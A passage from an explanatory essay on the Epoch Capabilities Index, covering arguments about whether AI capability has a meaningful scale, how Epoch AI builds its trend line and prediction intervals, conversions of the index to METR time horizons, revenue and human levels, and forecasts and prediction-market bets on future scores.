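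The same problem arises when schools measure pupils' progress. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that the models used to assess teachers require a rise from 15 to 20 points to represent the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30. Otherwise, conclusions about which pupils gained more depend on arbitrary choices of scale. The number of right answers doesn't meet this requirement when the questions differ in difficulty.

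Stevens thought that most of psychologists' scales were ordinal, but he saw little use in banning averages on them, since averaging often led to fruitful results. The averages are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticising the use of his categories to guide the design of statistical software. It is therefore more useful to ask how unequal the ECI's points might be than whether they are perfectly equal.

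### The argument that capability has no good vertical axis

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argues that the problem goes deeper than the choice of curve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say how fast AI is improving, or how big a leap was, we need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of capability.
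2. A test score is two steps away from capability. It reflects the ability to do well on the test, which in turn reflects what we care about. Loose links are enough for a ranking, but amounts carry over only if both links are almost exact.
3. No current measure has links that tight.
4. We can therefore say that one model is more capable than another, but we can't reliably say by how much.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Lewis raises two objections to the ECI, one about the choice of curve and the other that designers fit their tests to current models. In support of the second, he calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, which could be because the newer benchmarks suit the strengths of reasoning models. He concedes that the difference may instead reflect the difficulty of estimating the older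 benchmarks' slopes, since most test results are from recent models, which score near the limits of those benchmarks.

He also mentions a case in which the scale conflicts with people's impressions. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by about twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, though many people found the later jump less impressive. The researchers suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable, or that the estimates for the early models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps come mostly from the formula.

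Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that minutes are a unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to those minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI research.

### Replies to the argument

Some readers replied that even temperature isn't as simple as the argument implies. One pointed out that different kinds of thermometer agree exactly only at the points where people calibrate them, and that a chemist and a cosmologist might want different scales. Lewis makes a similar comparison, noting that physicists improved their thermometers and their theory of heat together, and that AI measurement could develop in a similar way. But AI measures have few fixed points to calibrate against, and the differences between them are more than small distortions.

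On LessWrong, where Lewis also posted the argument, a reader defended the ECI by citing its correlation of 0.85 with METR's time horizons. Lewis accepts that such correlations support the idea that some models are more capable than others, but they don't establish that a point means the same at every level of the scale. The ECI also has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, yet nobody would measure progress in ranks, because a company could make progress look faster by splitting one release into ten.

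Another reader recommended taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns its exponential growth into a straight line like the ECI's. Lewis replied that a straighter graph doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

A stronger reply to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is that a line that has been straight so far might still give good predictions on a warped scale, provided the warp doesn't change. A forecaster who wants to predict next year's benchmark scores doesn't need every point to represent the same amount of capability, and can test the method against new results. Lewis's argument is therefore a strong objection to treating 14 points a year as a constant gain in general capability, but a weak objection to using the trend to predict scores on similar tests.

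Lewis's second premise may also be too strong. As the squeezed scale illustrates, points need to be only roughly equal to show whether progress has sped up at all. Lewis accepts that people can sometimes compare the sizes of gaps without a proper scale, for example when they judge that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than Iceland is from the United States. Such comparisons could reveal very large differences in pace, but couldn't distinguish 14 points a year from 15.

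### Borrowing a unit from outside

One possible repair is to express progress in something that already has a natural unit, such as time, computing power or money.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* counts METR's time horizon among the more natural measures. If a long task is a series of independent steps, a doubling of the horizon also has a concrete meaning: the AI fails about half as often at each step. An AI that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. If its failure rate falls to 0.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 138.

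But the length of a task depends on who does it. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers completed tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the outsiders whom METR timed. The doubling time wouldn't change if everyone were slower by the same factor, but it would if METR timed more experienced people on the longer tasks. Treating the horizon as a measure of capability also assumes that a task twice as long demands twice the ability. Lewis thinks this is unlikely, because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them.

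Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, can also provide a unit. An analyst can estimate how much compute an older training method would need to match a new model. This "effective compute" has a true zero, so the analyst can call one method ten times as efficient as another. But a tenfold increase doesn't necessarily make a model ten times as capable, or add the same amount of capability each time. For the newest models, the analyst also has to assume that the older method would keep improving at a scale where nobody has tried it.

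Economic indicators come closest to what many people want to know, and Lewis considers them the least bad summary. What customers will pay for an upgrade is evidence of what it is worth to them. But treating revenue as a measure of capability assumes that prices, competition and the speed of adoption don't distort it. For example, a price war could halve a company's revenue without making its model any worse.

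The link between ability and economic value also looks weak in practice. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain, with many caveats. Engineers may have used part of the benefit to make their work more pleasant, or needed time to learn the tools. An index measured in dollars would have left out much of the technical progress in those years, although an employer deciding whether to buy the tools might still prefer it.

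## Extrapolating an index to a date

If the ECI follows the line that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, the best model will score 180 in mid-September 2027. Starting from the November 2026 record score and keeping the same slope gives April 2027 instead. A score of 180 doesn't by itself show what a model could do, because the index isn't defined in terms of tasks, money or human ability.

A forecast of this kind takes five steps, and each adds its own error:

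1. The forecaster fits a trend to past records. New models have the least settled scores, and revisions of 1.5 to 3 points, like those of summer 2026, are worth five to eleven weeks at 14.2 points a year.
2. The forecaster extends the trend. If the true pace differs from the fitted one by 2 points a year, the forecast is off by 2 points after one year and by 6 after three.
3. The forecaster picks a score to stand for a milestone, such as AI that can do a month's work alone. A mistake of 7 points here moves the date by half a year.
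4. The forecaster reads off the date. The 13 reasoning models that set records came out 53 days apart on average, so the actual record can trail a correct line for weeks.
5. The forecaster attaches an interval. It usually covers errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not a change of pace or a badly chosen milestone.

### Dates for 180 and 200

The September line is at 169.95 on 1 January 2027 and rises by 0.0388 points a day. At that rate it gains the remaining 10.05 points in 259 days and reaches 180 on 17 September 2027. The table shows the same calculation with other starting points and slopes.

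| Starting point | Points a year | Reaches 180 | Reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The September line | 14.2 | Mid-September 2027 | February 2029 |
| The same line, refitted with two later records | 15.9 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 174 in November 2026 | 14.2 | April 2027 | September 2028 |
| 174 in November 2026 | 20 | Late February 2027 | Late February 2028 |
| 174 in November 2026 | 6 | November 2027 | March 2031 |

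The two later records are GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The frontier rose roughly 20 points in the year to November 2026, compared with 6 points a year before reasoning models.

For a target as near as 180, the starting point matters about as much as the slope. Starting from the latest record instead of the line brings the date forward by five months, and all the dates in the table for this target fall within nine months. For 200, the slope matters far more, and the dates spread over three years.

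The choice between the rows depends on how to interpret Claude Fable 5.2's score. If the model is an outlier, the next records should fall back towards the line. This happened after o1, which was 1.6 points above the line; the next record-setter was 0.4 points below it. If capability jumped once and then resumed its old pace, the third row is right. If the pace has changed, the fourth row is closer. One model's score isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

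### How Epoch AI builds its interval

Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent prediction interval around its line, meant to contain the score of the next record-setting model. It starts with the 500 resampled versions of the index. Each version gives every model except the two anchors a slightly different score, and Epoch AI finds the frontier and fits a line in each one. Then it places a bell-shaped curve around each line, as wide as the scatter of the records around that line, and averages the 500 curves:

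```
P(next record is below x at date t) = average of T((x − a − b × t) / s)
```

In each version, a and b are the line's intercept and slope, and s is the typical distance of a record from the line. T is the cumulative Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal curve because a dozen or so records give only a rough estimate of s. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the result.

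For 12 November 2026, the line gives 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Published record scores typically differ from the line by about 1.2 points, which alone would produce a margin of about 2 points on either side, so most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the scores themselves. The interval extends further upwards than downwards, probably because several early scores could be much too high but not much too low, and lower early scores would make the line steeper. For example, o1-mini's interval runs from 3.7 points below its score to 1.4 above.

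Epoch AI's method omits the uncertainty that comes from fitting a line to only a handful of releases. A different handful would have given a different line even with perfect scores, so a textbook prediction interval also widens with distance from the data. Five months past the last record, this would make the part of the interval due to scatter about a fifth wider. Epoch AI's intervals do widen, from 8.0 points in June 2026 to 10.1 in January 2027, but only because errors in the scores change the line's slope.

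The same interval also gives a range of dates for reaching a given score. Its upper edge passes 170 in mid-August 2026, the trend line in early January 2027, and the lower edge, extended slightly beyond the published table, in April 2027. The range spans eight months, even though 170 was only 7.5 points above the record at the time. The first model to score above 170 was Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, well inside that range.

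### Testing the interval on two new records

Two models set records after Epoch AI fitted the line:

| Model | Release | Line | 90% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.3 to 173.9 | 174 |

GPT-6 Astra fell inside the interval, and Claude Fable 5.2 landed almost exactly on the upper edge. thezvi gave Fable's score as 173.4, so whether it counts as a miss depends on rounding. Even a clear miss would not prove the interval faulty, because a sound 90 percent interval should miss one record in ten. Both records were well above the line, by about three and five months of progress, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

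In its newsletter, Epoch AI called the jump notable and said Claude Fable 5.2 scored above an extrapolation of the trend before GPT-6 Astra. It also cautioned that the score is "just one data point" in the debate about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

The new records use the Bayesian scale, while the line uses the old one. Epoch AI reports that the switch changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 6-point lead.

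The best models are the hardest to measure precisely. In the toy model of *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath's hardest private problems corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 ECI points. A score of 95 percent gives a less precise estimate, 176 ± 4, because the test is nearly saturated. At a growth rate of 14.2 points a year, the uncertainty in the date grows from under three weeks to more than three months. According to the post, its curves depend on very simplified assumptions.

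Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9 percent, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to the effect of this cut-off. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a scatter of 10 percentage points, a score of 99.9 percent best fits a model about 21 index points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a cut-off of 99 percent, the best fit would be about 17 points above. Other benchmarks would reduce the difference in the full index, but a model with many perfect scores could still gain or lose a few weeks of apparent progress.

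The Bayesian method also makes it easier to check a forecast that a model will pass a given score. Epoch AI can now estimate a 72 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The same draws could give the probability that a model's true score is above 180, which is more useful than the date when a central estimate first passes 180.

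### A good year for straight lines, and a bad one

The case for extrapolation is that it would have worked well for most of the reasoning era. A line fitted only to the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.1 points a year. Extended past August 2025, it gives these predictions:

| Model | Release | Predicted by the line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
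| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

For ten months, the line's predictions were never off by more than 2.3 points, or two months of progress. The test is slightly too easy because it uses scores from September 2026, while a forecaster in August 2025 would have had earlier, rougher ones. The result is still impressive because the line wasn't based on any theory of AI progress.

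The same method would have failed badly in April 2024. A line from GPT-4 to that month's version of GPT-4 Turbo rises by 1.3 points a year and reaches 150 in 2041, but GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Starting the line in late 2021, when progress was faster, would have given a slope of about 8 points a year and a prediction of early 2027, still a year and a half late.

Nothing in the records up to April 2024 pointed to the later acceleration. The good predictions after August 2025 depended on starting the trend line after the acceleration, which was possible only once it had happened.

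One clear break in about five years of data is weak evidence of how often breaks occur. If they came at random, once every four years on average, a two-year forecast would have about a 39 percent chance of including one. If November 2026 turns out to be another break, the chance is higher. An interval built from scatter around a single line omits this risk, so it is too narrow for dates more than a few months away.

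### From index points to time horizons

A date for 180 becomes more informative if a score of 180 corresponds to something familiar. Ho and colleagues tried this with METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line between a model's capability and the logarithm of its horizon, using a random 60 percent of the models, and tested it on the remaining 40 percent. The fit explained 85 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.85) and gave this formula, with C as capability on their raw scale:

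```
time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)
```

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, gets a horizon of about three hours. The horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points, slightly fewer than the 5 Epoch AI quoted at launch.

The combined score did better than most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it had data for only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get from so few.

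Epoch AI later used the ECI to predict the horizons of three models from late 2025. Mordi reports an R² of 0.92 and predictions of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes, or 4.9 hours, nearly twice the prediction. Such a fit can have a high R² and still miss by a factor of two, because its models have horizons ranging from minutes to hours.

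Mordi nevertheless treated the predictions as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was the most reliable of the three on long tasks. The predictions were mostly a conversion of its higher ECI score into hours, so they add little evidence beyond that score. The prediction errors may also follow a pattern. The formula from Ho and colleagues predicts a time horizon of about 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while METR estimates 12. Claude models tend to be better at using tools than would be expected from their general scores, which helps them on METR's tasks.

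These errors matter for dates. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of one working month, or about 170 hours:

| Link between the ECI and the horizon | Score for one month | Date on the September line |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, shifted to match Claude Opus 4.6 | 172 | February 2027 |
| Formula as published | 176 | June 2027 |
| Three hours at 150, doubling every 5 points | 179 | August 2027 |

The dates from the three versions differ by half a year, even before counting any error in the trend. Under the first version, Claude Fable 5.2 had already passed the milestone in November 2026. A one-month horizon is more than fifty times the horizon that the formula gives GPT-5, the top model in the list published by Ho and colleagues. All three versions therefore depend on a link found among tasks that take minutes or hours still holding for tasks that take weeks.

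### Links to revenue and to human levels

AI Futures, a forecasting group, has linked the index to revenue, which grows about tenfold for every 15 points. At 14.2 points a year, revenue would grow almost ninefold a year. Claude Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the trend line, which would correspond to 2.5 times the revenue, but revenue doesn't rise that much on the day a better model is released. The link is therefore more plausible for describing growth over several years than for predicting when revenue will reach a particular figure.

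Other forecasters compare models with people. The researchers who extended the ECI to four abilities also placed nine human groups on those scales, from average people to committees of experts. For each plausible set of abilities, they took the frontier's pace over the last year and a half and extended it until it reached each group. Their forecasts date from the end of August 2026 and come from the six of their ten runs that agreed with one another:

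| Ability | Next crossing | Later crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Single experts, by spring 2027 | Top performers, by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks with tools) | Skilled generalists, around September 2026 | Committees of experts, by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | All groups probably passed already | – |

In the other four runs, AI is about to pass every human group on agentic capabilities, while the best models are still below the average person on fluid intelligence. A forecaster could therefore report either that AI has passed average people at abstract puzzles or that it hasn't, depending on which solution the calculation found. Even among the six agreeing runs, some of the 95 percent intervals extend to about 2035.

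The main weakness is the human data, which for agentic capabilities comes from a handful of measurements. More measurements would probably narrow the dates more than a better trend line would. The labels can also mislead. Every model in the analysis from 2023 onward is above the human groups on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but this does not show that the 2023 models were better scientists than a committee of experts, because the tests for this ability reward broad recall. On one set of questions about hazardous chemistry, experts in the field scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent.

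### Forecasts of the score itself

A forecast of the index itself is easier to check because it needs no milestone. In October 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that capability would reach about 4.4 raw units by October 2028, based on a rise of 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). On the ECI scale, that is about 192 points, with a rise of 13 points a year (11 to 16). They called the extrapolation naive and noted that it ignores what drives the trend.

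After thirteen months, the frontier is ahead of their forecast. Their growth rate implies a score of roughly 164 to 167 points by November 2026, depending on whether the projection starts from GPT-5 or from their slightly higher trend line, but the actual record was 174. If the frontier rose from there by 14.2 points a year, it would reach 192 in February 2028, eight months earlier than they forecast. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has re-estimated the scale since they wrote.

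They also translated the projection into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The published formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Neither matches 17 weeks, so that figure must come from a somewhat different calculation. An error of only 0.2 units doubles the horizon.

People have also bet on the index. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a play-money market based on a question from AI Digest's AI 2026 Forecasting Survey. Its probabilities in spring 2026 were:

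| Highest score in 2026 | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Below 160 | 6% | 4% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% | 6% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180 or more | 14% | 19% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the traders' median forecast was about 172 in March and 174 in April. Extending the early March record at 14.2 points a year gives about 170 for the end of the year, as the September line later did. In April, traders gave a 73 percent chance of a score of 170 or more, so most of them expected progress to beat the trend. By November the record was 174, which was in the band traders had thought most likely but within about a point of the next band.

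The market's forecast was closer than the trend line's, although one year is not enough to conclude that traders are generally better. Traders also gave a much wider range. In April, the middle 90 percent of their forecast ran from about 161 to beyond 185, compared with 166 to 176 for the September line's forecast for 31 December. Traders were forecasting further ahead, but they also had to allow for a change in the growth rate.

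Under Manifold's rules, the question is settled using Epoch AI's most recent official scores, even if the method has changed. If the meaning of the scores changes, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who settles the market, may adjust them to match the old scale or declare the result ambiguous. He may also adjust or reject scores inflated by training on the test questions. Without such rules, a published forecast becomes hard to check once Epoch AI changes the anchors of its scale.
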